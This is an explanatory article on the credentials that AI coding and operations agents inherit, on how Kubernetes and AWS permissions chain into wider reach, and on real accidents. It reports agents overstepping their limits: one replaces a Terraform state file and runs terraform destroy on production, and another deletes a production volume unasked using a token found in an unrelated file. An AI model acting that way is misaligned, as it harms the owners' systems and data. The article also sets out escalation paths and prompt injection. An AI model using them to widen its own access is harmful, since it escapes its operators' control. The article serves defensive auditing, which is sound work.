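# Sandboxing AI agents that hold infrastructure credentials

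## What does an agent hold when it holds infrastructure credentials?

DevOps engineers, who build and run the servers, clusters and cloud accounts behind a company's software, have begun to hand some of this work to AI agents. An agent is a program in which a language model runs commands or tool calls in a loop, reading each result before choosing the next step. The AWS post *Balancing speed and safety* reports that coding agents now query databases and modify infrastructure as well as edit code. To do this they need infrastructure credentials, which are keys, tokens, certificates or role sessions that let their holder read or change clusters, cloud accounts or hosting platforms. A mistake that would otherwise spoil one repository can then damage a production system that serves real users. The usual precaution is to run the agent in a sandbox, which restricts the files, processes and network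 addresses it can reach. But if the agent holds a working production credential, any request that the sandbox lets through takes effect outside it.

Agents often hold infrastructure credentials that nobody decided to give them. In *Don't let AI Coding agents inherit your trust*, Petersen (2026), a consultant at Eficode, describes asking a coding agent to investigate how to repackage a set of operations scripts for Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software in containers across a cluster of machines. When he checked on the agent, he noticed it running kubectl, the Kubernetes command-line tool, against a production cluster. It was inspecting the cluster to understand what it had to package, which Petersen thought reasonable, and nothing broke. But it troubled him that the agent could also have read the cluster's secrets and sent them elsewhere. He had never granted it access to the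 cluster; it had access because he had started it from his own terminal.

### The loop and the engineer's authority

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) defines agentic computing as AI models acting on a user's behalf "by repeatedly calling tools in a loop". The model only produces text. A surrounding program, the harness, sends it the task and a list of available tools, and the model replies with a tool call, such as a shell command. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the text so far (the context) and sends it all back to the model, which produces the next call. The loop repeats until the model indicates that the task is complete. *Coding Agents Aren't Enough!* (2026) finds the same loop in Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI, Google's Gemini CLI and several editor-based products, which differ in their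 interface, their model and how they mediate tool use.

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) points out two properties of the loop that matter for security. First, the agent picks its tools and their arguments at run time, so nobody can tell from the task which commands it will run. Petersen asked for an investigation, and the agent chose the kubectl commands as the loop ran. Second, every tool result goes back into the context, where it can influence the agent's next choice.

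The shell is a coding agent's broadest tool because an unrestricted command can use the network and read secrets with all of the user's privileges. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) ranks executing commands above reading and writing files for this reason, and Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* states, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." A program normally passes its user identity and its environment variables, which are named values, to any program it starts. Because file permissions depend on the user, a command that the agent starts can open the engineer's SSH keys, cloud credentials and kubeconfig, and the operating system does not distinguish the agent's request from the engineer's. If the engineer signed in to a cloud account in the morning, the token from that login is still on disk when the agent runs its first command.

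Security researchers call this arrangement ambient authority, meaning that a program has power because of where it runs, without anyone granting that power for each use. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) applies the term to skills, which are add-on packages of instructions and scripts. Many frameworks run skills directly on the user's machine, where each one inherits the full privileges of the host process.

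Many harnesses ask the engineer for approval before running a command. Claude Code does this in manual mode, while in auto mode a classifier reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones. These settings control whether a command starts, but they don't limit what it can do once it is running.

It is harder to say how often an agent uses authority that its task does not require. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) reports tests of a small agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with five tools. The agent ran through four risk scenarios ten times each without protections. In one scenario, it used the shell in 40% of runs although file reading and writing would have sufficed. In another, it accessed secrets stored in environment variables in every run. Ten runs of an agent set up to demonstrate the risk cannot give a rate for ordinary work. Petersen's later experience is at least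 consistent with these results. After the kubectl episode, he ran his sessions in a sandbox that recorded blocked access. During tasks that looked routine, he saw file scans moving toward credential files and dependency resolution trying to access paths unrelated to it.

### Kubeconfig files and contexts

The file that exposed Petersen's cluster was in all likelihood a kubeconfig, which tells Kubernetes tools which clusters exist and how to log in to each. By default kubectl looks for it under the name `config` in the `.kube` directory of the user's home. The file lists clusters with their addresses, users with their certificates, tokens or passwords, and contexts. A context is a named entry that pairs a cluster with a user and a default namespace, a namespace being a division within a cluster, such as one team's area. An engineer who looks after three environments might have this file, in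 which the words in capitals stand for real addresses and tokens:

```yaml
apiVersion: v1
kind: Config
current-context: dev
clusters:
- name: dev-cluster
  cluster: {server: DEV_ADDRESS}
- name: staging-cluster
  cluster: {server: STAGING_ADDRESS}
- name: prod-cluster
  cluster: {server: PROD_ADDRESS}
users:
- name: dev-user
  user: {token: DEV_TOKEN}
- name: staging-user
  user: {token: STAGING_TOKEN}
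- name: prod-admin
  user: {token: PROD_TOKEN}
contexts:
- name: dev
  context: {cluster: dev-cluster, user: dev-user, namespace: shop}
- name: staging
  context: {cluster: staging-cluster, user: staging-user, namespace: shop}
- name: prod
  context: {cluster: prod-cluster, user: prod-admin, namespace: shop}
```

With `current-context` at `dev`, the command `kubectl get pods` lists what is running in the `shop` namespace of the development cluster. It is easy to take that line for a safety setting. It is only a default. Kubernetes' *Organizing Cluster Access Using kubeconfig Files* gives the order in which kubectl decides: a `--context` flag on the command line comes before the current context, and `--user` and `--cluster` flags come before whatever the context names. The default namespace gives way to a flag in the same manner. So this command goes straight to production from a session that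 the engineer set to development:

```
kubectl --context=prod --namespace=payments get secrets
```

It also leaves `current-context` at `dev`, so an engineer who checks the setting afterwards will see nothing unusual. An agent does not have to guess the name `prod`, because `kubectl config view` prints every context in the file.

Pointing kubectl at a different file is not much stronger protection. The `KUBECONFIG` environment variable can name a file that contains only the development cluster, but a `--kubeconfig` flag overrides the variable, and any command running as the same user can still read the production file in the home directory. The variable can also list several files, which kubectl merges, so contexts from an old project can remain available beside the current ones.

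### Credentials in other places

The AWS command-line tool keeps its settings in named profiles, stored in two plaintext files in the `.aws` directory. A profile may contain long-term access keys, which AWS advises against because they never expire. It may instead refer to an IAM role, a set of cloud permissions that a person or program takes on for a limited session. The tool then fetches temporary credentials, caches them on disk and renews them automatically when they expire. Short lifetimes limit how long a thief can use credentials copied to another machine, but they do little to restrict an agent on the engineer's own machine, which can let the tool renew the credentials for as long as the underlying login lasts.

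Single sign-on widens an agent's access. AWS's configuration reference includes an example in which `dev` and `prod` profiles share one sign-on session and differ only in the role they request. An engineer who logs in to work on development has then also logged in for production, and a command needs only `--profile prod` to use that access. The `AWS_PROFILE` variable sets a default profile, but a command can override it, as it can the current context in Kubernetes. The AWS CLI also has an `export-credentials` command that prints a session's keys in plain text. If an agent runs it, the keys enter the model's context.

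An agent's credentials may not be stored in a file. AWS explains that when a virtual machine in its cloud has a role attached, code running there can get temporary credentials for that role from the instance metadata service, a local service that provides information about the machine. An engineer who searches the disk for exposed credentials will miss these.

Programs in a Kubernetes cluster log in with service accounts, which are identities meant for software. Each pod (one or more containers that run together) has a service account, and by default the cluster places a token for it in the pod's file system at `/var/run/secrets/kubernetes.io/serviceaccount/token`, according to Kubernetes' *Configure Service Accounts for Pods*. An agent in a pod therefore has a Kubernetes login from the moment it starts, unless an administrator has set `automountServiceAccountToken` to false. Current versions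 of Kubernetes issue tokens with a limited lifetime and revoke them shortly after the pod is deleted. Administrators can still create tokens that never expire, and versions before 1.22 created long-term tokens automatically.

Pipelines, the automated steps that test, build and often deploy software when someone changes the code, are another source of credentials. The steps that deploy need credentials for the place they deploy to, and pipeline systems usually supply these to a job as environment variables or mounted files. Goel also lists logs as a place to look, because a failing step may print a token into a log that an agent can read.

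Hosting platforms, which run applications and databases for customers, issue API tokens that let programs send commands to the platform. Engineers commonly keep such a token in an environment variable or in a `.env` file, often in the project directory. An agent that reads through the project to understand it may find the token even if it isn't looking for credentials.

Credentials in Terraform state files are easier to overlook. Terraform creates infrastructure from configuration files and records the resources it manages in a state file. *Manage sensitive data in your configuration*, from Terraform's developer HashiCorp, warns that this file can include initial database passwords and API tokens, and that Terraform stores local state in plaintext. Marking a value as `sensitive` hides it from ordinary terminal output, but the state file still contains it and `terraform output -json` prints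 it in full. Since version 1.10, authors can declare some values `ephemeral`, which keeps them out of state. Remote storage can keep the file off the laptop, but anyone with read access to the remote copy can still read the secrets in it. An agent asked to explain an infrastructure repository has an ordinary reason to open the state file, and may read a database password when it does.

### What the credential permits

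These files and tokens authenticate the caller, which means they establish who is calling. The server separately decides what that caller may do, which is called authorization. In the example above, `PROD_TOKEN` proves to the production cluster that the caller is a certain user. Whether that user may list the secrets in `payments` depends on the cluster's role-based access control (RBAC) rules, which determine who may do what to which kind of object. The kubeconfig doesn't contain those rules, so an entry called `viewer` may have more rights than one called `prod-admin`. The command `kubectl auth whoami` is a sensible first check because it shows the name and groups that the cluster assigns to a caller, but it doesn't list permissions. The name `readOnly` in a cloud profile is likewise only a label, and the policies attached to the role in the cloud account set the limits.

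An agent can use its credentials to do whatever the server allows. In a post on agent access, AWS advises engineers to assume that "an agent can do anything within its granted entitlements". An engineer's permissions tend to match the most demanding job the engineer ever does, such as repairing production. An agent started from the engineer's shell has all of those permissions, even for a task as small as renaming a variable.

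Security engineers use the term blast radius for everything an agent could read, change or destroy, whether by mistake or under an attacker's control. For a coding agent with no credentials, the blast radius is roughly the machine and the repository. With credentials, it includes whatever the server permits, and frequently more, because the agent can often use one credential to obtain others.

Attackers usually manipulate an agent through prompt injection, which means planting text in material the agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. This works because the agent's loop puts command output, documentation and log lines in the same context as the engineer's request. A harness cannot simply forbid the model to act on what it reads. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that an agent has to take direction from a tool's documentation to use the tool, and that it is difficult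 to distinguish this influence from the harmful kind.

A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its authority for a person who lacks that authority. In *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture*, Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues (2026) cite Hardy's 1988 paper, in which the deputy "serves two masters and carries some authority from each" and cannot keep them apart. In a coding agent, they write, one master is the person who installed it and the other is whatever remote document or tool description it retrieved last. Planted text can confuse a deputy, but so can a direct request from a developer who lacks production rights to an agent that has them. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) traces both problems to one cause, which is that agents use real authority based on model judgements that may be wrong or manipulated. By that account,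 honest mistakes are part of the same problem as attacks, and better detection of malicious text would leave a good part of it unsolved.

### Laptop, pipeline and cluster

An agent on a laptop inherits the most varied credentials, because people accumulate logins for every environment they have worked on. It acts under the engineer's name, so a server's log may not show whether the engineer or the agent ran a command. The one natural advantage of this setup is that the engineer is nearby and can interrupt the agent, although Petersen, who checked in only occasionally, didn't see the kubectl commands until they were already running.

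An agent in a pipeline starts when something happens in a repository, such as a contributor opening a pull request (a proposal to change the code), and often nobody is watching. It has fewer credentials than a laptop agent, but they may include the ones that deploy to production, and it reads text from anyone who can open a pull request. Goel notes that even if the agent runs in a sandboxed container, the workflows it triggers run elsewhere, with production credentials and permission to deploy. The agent can therefore set off changes it could not make directly, even when its own environment looks harmless.

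The third setting is an agent that runs inside a cluster to handle incidents. Podala Narasimha describes one that takes tasks from chat messages, tickets and automatic alerts, reads logs and metrics, and calls the Kubernetes and cloud interfaces to investigate or repair a fault. It has its own service account and usually serves many people, some with fewer rights than it has, so it is the most likely of the three to become a confused deputy. The logs it reads come partly from programs that outsiders can influence, so an attacker may be able to plant an instruction in a log line without access to the cluster. Unlike a laptop agent that only edits code, an incident agent needs some access to production to be useful, and its operators have to decide how much to give it and whether it should hold the credentials itself.

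## How far does one credential reach beyond the repository?

An engineer can query a cluster for a login's permissions, but the list will usually be an accurate but incomplete account of what an agent could do with that login. Some permissions let the holder obtain a second credential with its own permissions, and the second may lead to a third. In this way, a login that can only start containers in one namespace can lead to a role that can delete services in another cloud account.

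### Direct and total reach

A credential's direct reach is the set of actions it permits, where an action is one operation on one resource, such as reading a particular storage bucket. Its total reach also includes everything permitted by any further credentials that can be obtained with it. To find the total reach, an auditor lists the actions the credential permits, adds any credentials obtainable through those actions, along with what those credentials permit, and repeats until a round adds nothing new.

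In symbols, let $C_0$ be the set of credentials the agent holds at the start. Let $P(c)$ be the set of actions that credential $c$ permits, and let $G(A)$ be the set of credentials that someone able to perform every action in the set $A$ could obtain. Then for each round $n = 0, 1, 2, \ldots$

$$A_n = \bigcup_{c \in C_n} P(c), \qquad C_{n+1} = C_n \cup G(A_n).$$

$C_n$ is the set of credentials after $n$ rounds, and $A_n$ is the set of actions they permit. The symbol $\cup$ merges sets, counting shared members once. $A_0$ is the direct reach. If the auditor treats all tokens for the same identity as one credential, an organization has finitely many credentials, so after some round $N$ no new ones appear and $C_{N+1} = C_N$. The total reach is then $A_N$.

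$G$ takes a set of actions because some links need two permissions together, such as permission to start a virtual machine and permission to give it a role. Other links add permissions to a login the agent already has, and the auditor can enter the login with its added permissions as a new credential.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) uses a similar idea called effective authority, which covers every operation that an agent can cause, "directly or through a credential or tool server in its reach". A tool server is a program that offers tools to an agent and often holds credentials of its own. An auditor who counts only the logins on a laptop will therefore underestimate the agent's effective authority if the agent can also call a server that holds an administrator's token.

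Direct reach alone can be far larger than a task requires. In an example from the same paper, a user connects a coding assistant to GitHub with a classic access token that has the `repo` scope. That token opens all of the user's repositories to the assistant and gives it roughly 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, although summarizing one repository's open issues takes only two read-only tools. The user can see this excess by looking at the token's scope, but finding the total reach requires knowing which permissions give access to other credentials.

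### Links inside a Kubernetes cluster

Kubernetes' *Using RBAC Authorization* explains that roles cannot contain deny rules, so a caller has the combined permissions of all the roles it has been given. Administrators assign roles through bindings. A RoleBinding applies in one namespace and a ClusterRoleBinding applies in all of them, so an auditor has to read the bindings as well as the roles.

Permission to create pods is among the permissions that extend a credential's reach furthest, though it looks like part of ordinary deployment work. Whoever creates a pod can run it under any service account in the namespace, and the program in the pod can then act with that account's permissions. The creator can also mount the namespace's Secrets, the objects in which Kubernetes stores passwords, tokens and keys, even if RBAC does not let the creator read them directly. Kubernetes' *Role Based Access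 Control Good Practices* warns that the same applies to permission to create the objects that manage pods, and advises administrators to regard boundaries within a namespace as weak. Access may also extend beyond the namespace, because a service account that belongs to one namespace can have permissions across the cluster.

A role's description can understate what its holder can do. For example, a person with Kubernetes' built-in `edit` role cannot view or change roles, but can run pods as any service account in the namespace and so use that account's permissions. The built-in `view` role excludes Secrets because a Secret may contain a service account's token, which would also give access to that account's permissions.

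A pod's creator can reach even more if the cluster accepts privileged pods, which have extensive access to the node, the machine they run on. From the node, a program may be able to read other containers' data and use the credentials of system services. Permission to create persistent volumes, which describe storage for pods, can have the same effect because a volume can point at the node's file system.

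Reading Secrets is a more obvious link, but administrators can misjudge how much it exposes. RBAC distinguishes `get`, which fetches one object by name, from `list`, which returns all of them, and `watch`, which reports changes. A `list` response includes the contents of every Secret as well as its name, so removing `get` but leaving `list` protects nothing. Some Secrets hold the non-expiring tokens that administrators can still create. AWS's *Identity and Access Management*, a guide for its managed Kubernetes service EKS, describes how a program outside the cluster, such as the build server Jenkins, logs in with one.

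A caller with the RBAC permission `pods/exec` can execute commands in running pods and read their files, including any service account tokens. This gives access only to the accounts of running pods, whereas permission to create pods gives access to every service account in the namespace. Podala Narasimha would withhold `pods/exec` from operations agents, along with access to Secrets, token requests and RBAC's own objects, because each is a direct path to greater privileges.

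An auditor looking for `pods/exec` may overlook `nodes/proxy`, which gives access to the kubelet, the program that runs pods on each node. Kubernetes warns in its version 1.36 documentation that `get` on `nodes/proxy` is not a read-only permission, since a caller can use it to execute commands in every pod on the node. These calls also bypass the audit log and admission control. Monitoring programs have often had this permission for harmless reasons, such as collecting metrics. Administrators can replace it with the narrower kubelet permissions of Kubernetes' *KEP-2862* (2024), which became stable in version 1.36, but someone still has to find and change the old grants.

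A caller with `create` permission on `serviceaccounts/token` can request a token for an existing service account from the API server, the part of Kubernetes that receives all requests to the cluster. The request doesn't require a pod, so it leaves no unfamiliar container for a colleague to notice.

The Kubernetes verbs `escalate` and `bind` exempt an account from limits on granting permissions. Without `escalate` on roles, users can create a role only if they already have every permission in it. The same limit applies when they bind anyone to a role, unless they have `bind` on that role. An agent that can create role bindings and has `bind` on a powerful role can therefore give that role to its own account. Administrators can restrict `bind` to named roles, so the auditor should check which roles are named. If none are, the permission covers every role of that kind.

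The `impersonate` verb lets a caller send requests as another user, group or service account. According to Kubernetes' *User Impersonation*, it "either grants full impersonation or none at all", so the caller can do anything the other identity can do. Administrators can limit the impersonation of service accounts to one namespace, but not that of users and groups. Even with that limit, a service account from the namespace may have permissions outside it.

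Kubernetes 1.36 has a beta feature, enabled by default, that limits impersonation to particular actions. An administrator could let a program act as a certain user only to list pods in one namespace. But when this narrower check fails, the API server falls back to the old `impersonate` permission, so a cluster that has both kinds of rule is no safer than before.

Podala Narasimha recommends impersonation for agents that serve many people. If the agent sends each request as the person who asked for it, RBAC applies that person's permissions, so someone with few permissions cannot use the agent's to do more. The rule that allows impersonation must restrict whom the agent may impersonate. If it includes a cluster administrator, an attacker who takes over the agent has the administrator's permissions too.

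Some less familiar permissions also belong in an audit. A caller who can both request and approve client certificates can create one in the name of a Kubernetes system component. A caller who controls admission webhooks, which are outside services that inspect changes before the cluster accepts them, can read every object sent to them, including new Secrets. A caller who can change a namespace's labels may be able to relax its pod security rules, which could allow privileged pods again.

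Members of the group `system:masters` bypass RBAC completely, so removing their role bindings has no effect. In EKS clusters that use the older configuration method, the identity that created the cluster automatically belongs to this group, and AWS provides no way to remove it. If an engineer created such a cluster from a laptop with an everyday cloud role, that role may still control the cluster, even though no role binding shows it.

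### From the cluster to the cloud account

Programs in a cluster often need cloud services such as storage. An administrator can link a service account to an IAM role to avoid copying cloud keys into pods. In AWS's *IAM roles for service accounts*, the cluster gives a pod a signed token that identifies its service account. When the program calls AWS, the AWS library presents the token, and IAM checks the signature and returns temporary credentials for the role. According to Podala Narasimha, the equivalents on the other large clouds are Microsoft Entra Workload ID and Workload Identity Federation for GKE.

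This arrangement is much better than a permanent key in a file, but it lets anyone who can create pods in the namespace obtain the cloud role by choosing the right service account. AWS advises administrators to name the exact service account in the role's trust policy, which determines who may assume the role. This keeps out pods that run as other accounts, but it doesn't stop a caller who can start a pod as the permitted account. Seeing the problem requires checking both RBAC, which controls who can create pods, and IAM, which controls what the cloud role can do.

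A newer AWS feature, EKS Pod Identity, lets several service accounts share one role, so more than one service account can lead to the same cloud permissions. Both methods can also give access to other cloud accounts, the older one directly and Pod Identity through role chaining, in which a program uses one role's session to take on another role.

A pod may have cloud credentials even if nobody has mapped its service account to a role. AWS's *Restrict the use of host networking and block access to instance metadata* says that every EC2 virtual machine can use the instance metadata service by default. Cluster nodes are EC2 machines, and they have a role because they need to attach network interfaces and assign addresses to pods. A pod can obtain the node's credentials from the metadata service unless an administrator blocks the metadata address as part of sandboxing.

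In the usual EKS setup, the node's credentials allow every pod on it to attach and detach network interfaces, assign and release addresses, and pull images from the container registry. Giving a pod its own role does not remove this access. The AWS library uses the pod's role first, but a program in the pod can still request the node's credentials. According to AWS, if metadata access is open, containers may also be able to get the role credentials of other pods on the same node. In that case, an audit that counts only the role of each pod's own service account understates what the pod can reach.

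A cloud profile on a laptop can also be a cluster login, because EKS normally uses a caller's IAM role to decide which Kubernetes groups the caller belongs to. The profile can work even for clusters that are missing from the kubeconfig.

### Links between cloud roles

Inside the cloud, a credential reaches further most directly through permission to assume a role. To assume a role in another account, the caller's own policy must allow the request and the role's trust policy must accept the caller. Organizations use such roles to let one deployment system update many accounts, so separate accounts do not by themselves stop an agent, and the auditor has to follow the trust policies across each account boundary.

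Passing a role to a service is harder to recognize as a link. Many cloud services act through a role that the customer chooses during setup. In AWS's example, an application on a virtual machine needs temporary credentials to call other services. The person who sets up the machine needs the `iam:PassRole` permission to choose its role. That person never takes on the role but may control the program that runs with it.

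AWS gives the example of a user called Alice who isn't allowed to perform any actions in S3, its storage service. If she can pass a role that has S3 permissions to a service she controls, she can use that service to get around the limit on her own login. AWS advises against using a wildcard in `iam:PassRole`, the permission to pass roles, in most cases, because it could let someone pass any role and gain privileges that nobody intended. An auditor should check for `iam:PassRole` together with permission to create or change machines, functions and other services that run code, since either permission alone may be harmless.

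Permission to read stored data can also extend a credential's reach. A role that can read the bucket where a team keeps its Terraform state can obtain the passwords and tokens in that state. A role that can read every entry in a secret store, a service for keeping passwords and keys, can obtain even more. With some encryption settings, the role also needs permission to use the encryption key. These secrets may give access to systems outside the cloud's permission system. IAM can show that a role reads a certain bucket, but it has no record that an object in the bucket contains the password to a customer database.

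### A worked example

The following laptop is invented, and so are its numbers. Its kubeconfig has three contexts, for development, staging and production. The development and staging logins can each read pod logs in one namespace. The production login can read pod logs and create pods in one namespace, `shop`, which has four service accounts:

- `default` has no permissions.
- `web` can read the namespace's configuration objects.
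- `jobs` can read the status of pods.
- `reports` has no Kubernetes permissions, but an administrator has mapped it to a cloud role.

The cloud role can read twelve storage buckets and assume a deployment role in a second account, where the deployment role can update and delete five services. To keep the count short, we assume that `shop` contains no Secrets, the buckets hold no credentials, pods cannot use the metadata service, and the cluster rejects privileged pods and volumes that mount the node's files.

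The agent starts with three credentials that let it read logs in three places and create pods in one. These four actions are its direct reach. In the first round, creating pods gives it the tokens of four service accounts. `web` and `jobs` add one action each, and `reports` adds the ability to assume the cloud role, bringing the total to seven. In the second round, the cloud role adds twelve bucket reads and the ability to assume the deployment role, bringing the total to twenty. In the third, the deployment role adds five updates and five deletions. The fourth round yields no new credentials, so the total reach is thirty actions.

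Suppose an engineer removes one link, the cloud role's permission to assume the deployment role. This removes that permission and the ten actions that depend on it, leaving nineteen. The table also shows the result of removing a different link instead.

| Case | Credentials | Actions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Direct reach | 3 | 4 |
| Total reach | 9 | 30 |
| Total reach without permission to assume the deployment role | 8 | 19 |
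| Total reach without the mapping from `reports` to the cloud role | 7 | 6 |
| Total reach without pod creation in production | 3 | 3 |

Removing a link near the start of the path cuts off more, but that link is also more likely to be in use. If the engineer deploys through this login, taking away its permission to create pods stops those deployments. Moving `reports` to a namespace where the login cannot create pods would also reduce the count to six, and the reporting job could keep its access to the buckets.

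Removing a link can fail to reduce the agent's reach if a second path leads to the same role. If an administrator had also mapped `jobs` to the cloud role, the total reach would still be 30 actions, since assuming that role is already one of them. Removing the mapping from `reports` to the role would then leave all 30, because the agent could still assume the role through `jobs`. An engineer who removes a link should therefore recompute the total reach.

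The count also depends on the assumptions. If one of the twelve buckets held a state file with a database password, the count would include every operation that password permits, even though the Kubernetes and IAM rules were unchanged. If pods could use the metadata service, any pod the agent created could still use the node's role after an engineer had removed the mapping from `reports`.

### Reach and expected loss

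Thirty actions are not necessarily more dangerous than nineteen. The count gives the same weight to reading a development log and deleting a production service. It also leaves out how likely the agent is to do either. A better measure of risk is expected loss, the average damage that the owner should anticipate over some period, such as a year:

$$E[L] = \sum_{a \in A_N} p(a)\,d(a).$$

Here $L$ is the loss in that period and $E[L]$ its expected value, $a$ is an action in the total reach $A_N$, $p(a)$ is the probability that the agent performs the action harmfully during the period, and $d(a)$ is the damage if it does. The formula assumes that damages add up. But deleting a service and deleting its database may cause the same outage, so adding the two would count some of the damage twice. Deleting both a database and its backup does much more harm than the sum of the damage from deleting each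 alone, so combinations like that need their own entries.

Some invented figures for the laptop show how much the expected loss depends on the probabilities. If each of the twelve buckets has a 1% annual chance of a harmful read costing 20,000 euros, together they add 2,400 euros to the expected annual loss. If each of the ten deployment actions has a 0.1% annual chance of causing 500,000 euros of damage, together they add 5,000 euros, about twice as much. But nobody has the data to tell whether that chance is 0.1% or 0.01%, and at 0.01% the deployment actions would add only 500 euros, making the buckets the larger concern.

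Serious accidents with production credentials are rare in any single organization, and public accounts seldom include the number of agent sessions that ended without harm, so the accident rate is hard to estimate. An agent's behavior also depends on its model, its instructions, its tools and the material it reads, so a rate measured for one setup may not apply to another. Past frequencies are even less useful for predicting attacks, because attackers choose actions that work and change their methods when defenders respond.

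The available tests measure something narrower than $p(a)$. Parkinson and colleagues cite a comparison of eleven agents across 544 scenarios, in which six chose a tool with more privileges than necessary in over 30% of cases. This is reason to expect agents to use permissions they don't need, but we can't infer from it the chance that such a choice destroys a production database, since most uses of an overly powerful tool presumably do no damage. Podala Narasimha reports no measured rates of successful attack and instead assumes that a successful prompt injection gives the attacker full control of what the agent does next. That assumption is sensible for designing defenses, but it overstates the average loss if many injections achieve only part of their aim.

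Parkinson and colleagues propose a score that needs no probabilities. In their illustration, a read counts 1, a write 3 and an administrative action 9, and the score rises as a session gets closer to a forbidden combination of powers. They say the score is neither a probability of compromise nor an estimate of loss. With only the basic weights applied to the invented laptop, and if assuming a role counts as a write, the total reach scores 56 points, of which 33 (59%) depend on the deployment role. That role accounts for only 37% of the plain count, and the weighted share seems closer to what an engineer would worry about. The weights still count reading public images the same as reading customer records, but the paper handles confidential data separately, through the forbidden combinations.

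Knowing what a credential can reach is useful even when the probability of misuse is unknown. If the agent has no path to an action $a$, then $p(a)$ is zero, so an engineer who removes the only path to the deployment role does not need to know whether the chance of misuse was one in a thousand or one in ten thousand. The damage is also easier to estimate than the probability, because a team can find out how long it would take to rebuild a service and what the outage would cost.

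### Tools for computing reach

The simplest tools show what a credential can do directly. AWS's *Harden Kubernetes RBAC in Amazon EKS* recommends `kubectl auth can-i --list`, which can show the permissions of a chosen service account. It reports on one namespace at a time, and anyone running it for another account needs permission to impersonate that account. AWS also names two open-source tools for examining role bindings, kubectl-who-can and rbac-lookup. They help an auditor find everyone who can create pods in production, but the auditor still has to work out what further access creating pods gives them.

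KubeHound, an open-source tool from the monitoring company Datadog, also follows the links. According to Datadog, it connects to a cluster's API server, computes the paths an attacker could take from one foothold to another, and stores them in a graph database that engineers can query. Nodes in such a graph are things such as pods and identities, and a connection from one node to another means that control of the first gives control of the second. The closure is everything the auditor can reach by following connections from the starting credential.

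In a conference talk about KubeHound, Datadog (2024) asked which type of control would cut off the most attack paths, and by what percentage a new control had reduced them. These questions can be answered by hand for the laptop example, but Datadog's own systems had tens of thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of pods, far too many to test manually. For AWS accounts, Principal Mapper, an open-source tool from the security firm NCC Group, builds a graph of users and roles and searches it for ways to gain privileges.

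A graph can only contain links that the tool knows about and has permission to read. A cloud account's trust policies are stored in IAM and a cluster's role bindings in its API server, so an auditor who uses a separate tool for each may have to join the graphs at the service account, where the laptop's path crosses from one system to the other. Tools that read permissions also have no general way to tell what a password in a state file opens. They may miss a tool server that uses its own credential to act for the agent, or a repository where merged changes are deployed automatically. They may also report a path that an admission policy blocks.

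A pod that the agent creates can contact other programs inside the cluster, and some of them may accept requests without a credential. The closure as defined above leaves these programs out, so the auditor has to add them by hand. The graph can also go out of date, because a new binding or trust policy can open a path an hour after the scan. Running the tool regularly helps, but it requires a login that can read much of the cluster's configuration, and its output shows the best routes through the cluster. Neither the login nor the output should be on a machine where the agent can read it.

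## What has gone wrong without any attacker?

In the best-documented accidents, a single login or token let an agent damage a production system directly, without moving from one role to another, and no outsider had planted an instruction. Three of these accidents drew wide attention. In December 2025, Amazon's own coding agent played a part in an outage at Amazon Web Services. In February 2026, an agent deleted the infrastructure of an online course platform, and in April another deleted the database of a company that makes car-rental software. The owners of the course platform and the rental software wrote their own accounts. The only accounts of the Amazon outage come from unnamed employees and from Amazon, which disputes their version.

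### DataTalks.Club, February 2026

Alexey Grigorev of DataTalks.Club, a community that runs online courses in data engineering, wanted to use Claude Code to help move another website, AI Shipping Labs, to AWS. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, he explains that he already managed the course platform with Terraform and decided to add the new site to the same setup. Claude Code recommended keeping the two separate, but Grigorev overruled it because sharing a private network would save him perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

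At about 10 p.m. on 26 February, Grigorev let the agent run `terraform plan`, which lists the changes Terraform would make, and then `terraform apply`, which makes them. He had recently changed computers and left the state file on the old one, so Terraform had no record of any existing infrastructure and began to build all of it again. He noticed the long list of new resources, asked the agent about it and cancelled the command, but by then Terraform had created some duplicates.

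Grigorev told the agent to find the duplicates with the AWS command-line tool and delete only those. While it worked, he copied the Terraform folder from the old computer, state file included, and pointed the agent to the archive to compare the two sets of resources. The agent unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with the older one, which described the course platform. He didn't notice. The agent then output a message saying that it could not finish the job this way and would run `terraform destroy` instead, since Terraform had created the resources and could remove them more cleanly. That seemed logical to him, and he did not stop it.

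`terraform destroy` deletes whatever the state file lists. Before the swap, it would have deleted the duplicates created that evening, but after it the file listed production resources, so the command removed the database, the private network, the container cluster, the load balancers and the machine administrators log in through. The missing state file had caused the duplicates, but production was deleted only because the file was restored. Grigorev's timeline also mentions automatic approval, a setting that makes Terraform skip its usual confirmation request.

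AWS had been saving a copy of the database, called a snapshot, at 2 a.m. every night. Grigorev could not find the latest one, although an event log showed that AWS had made it. Around midnight he opened a support ticket, then upgraded to a support tier that added about 10% to his AWS bill. Support staff told him that the deletion had also removed the snapshots, but they found one that he could not see. They restored the database from it about 24 hours after the deletion. One table of course answers held 1,943,200 rows, and the platform held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries.

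Grigorev does not describe the credential, but it must have been an AWS login with permission to delete both the database and its backups. He blames himself for the accident. The database had no deletion protection, he had no backups outside Terraform's control, and he had let the agent run commands that he now reviews and runs himself. He had caught an earlier problem that evening because a long list of new resources looked wrong to him. He missed the second one because he was expecting a deletion, and the agent's message gave no sign that the target had changed.

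### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, PocketOS founder Jer Crane describes what happened on Friday 24 April. An agent in the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, the company's test environment. It ran into a credential mismatch and set out to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, on the hosting platform Railway.

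The agent needed an API token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. The agent used it in a single `volumeDelete` request, and the volume turned out to hold production data. Nine seconds later, the database and its volume-level backups were gone.

Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. But the people at PocketOS had also made a mistake, because they thought the token could only manage domains. It worked for every operation in Railway's API, and Crane writes that they would never have stored it if they had known.

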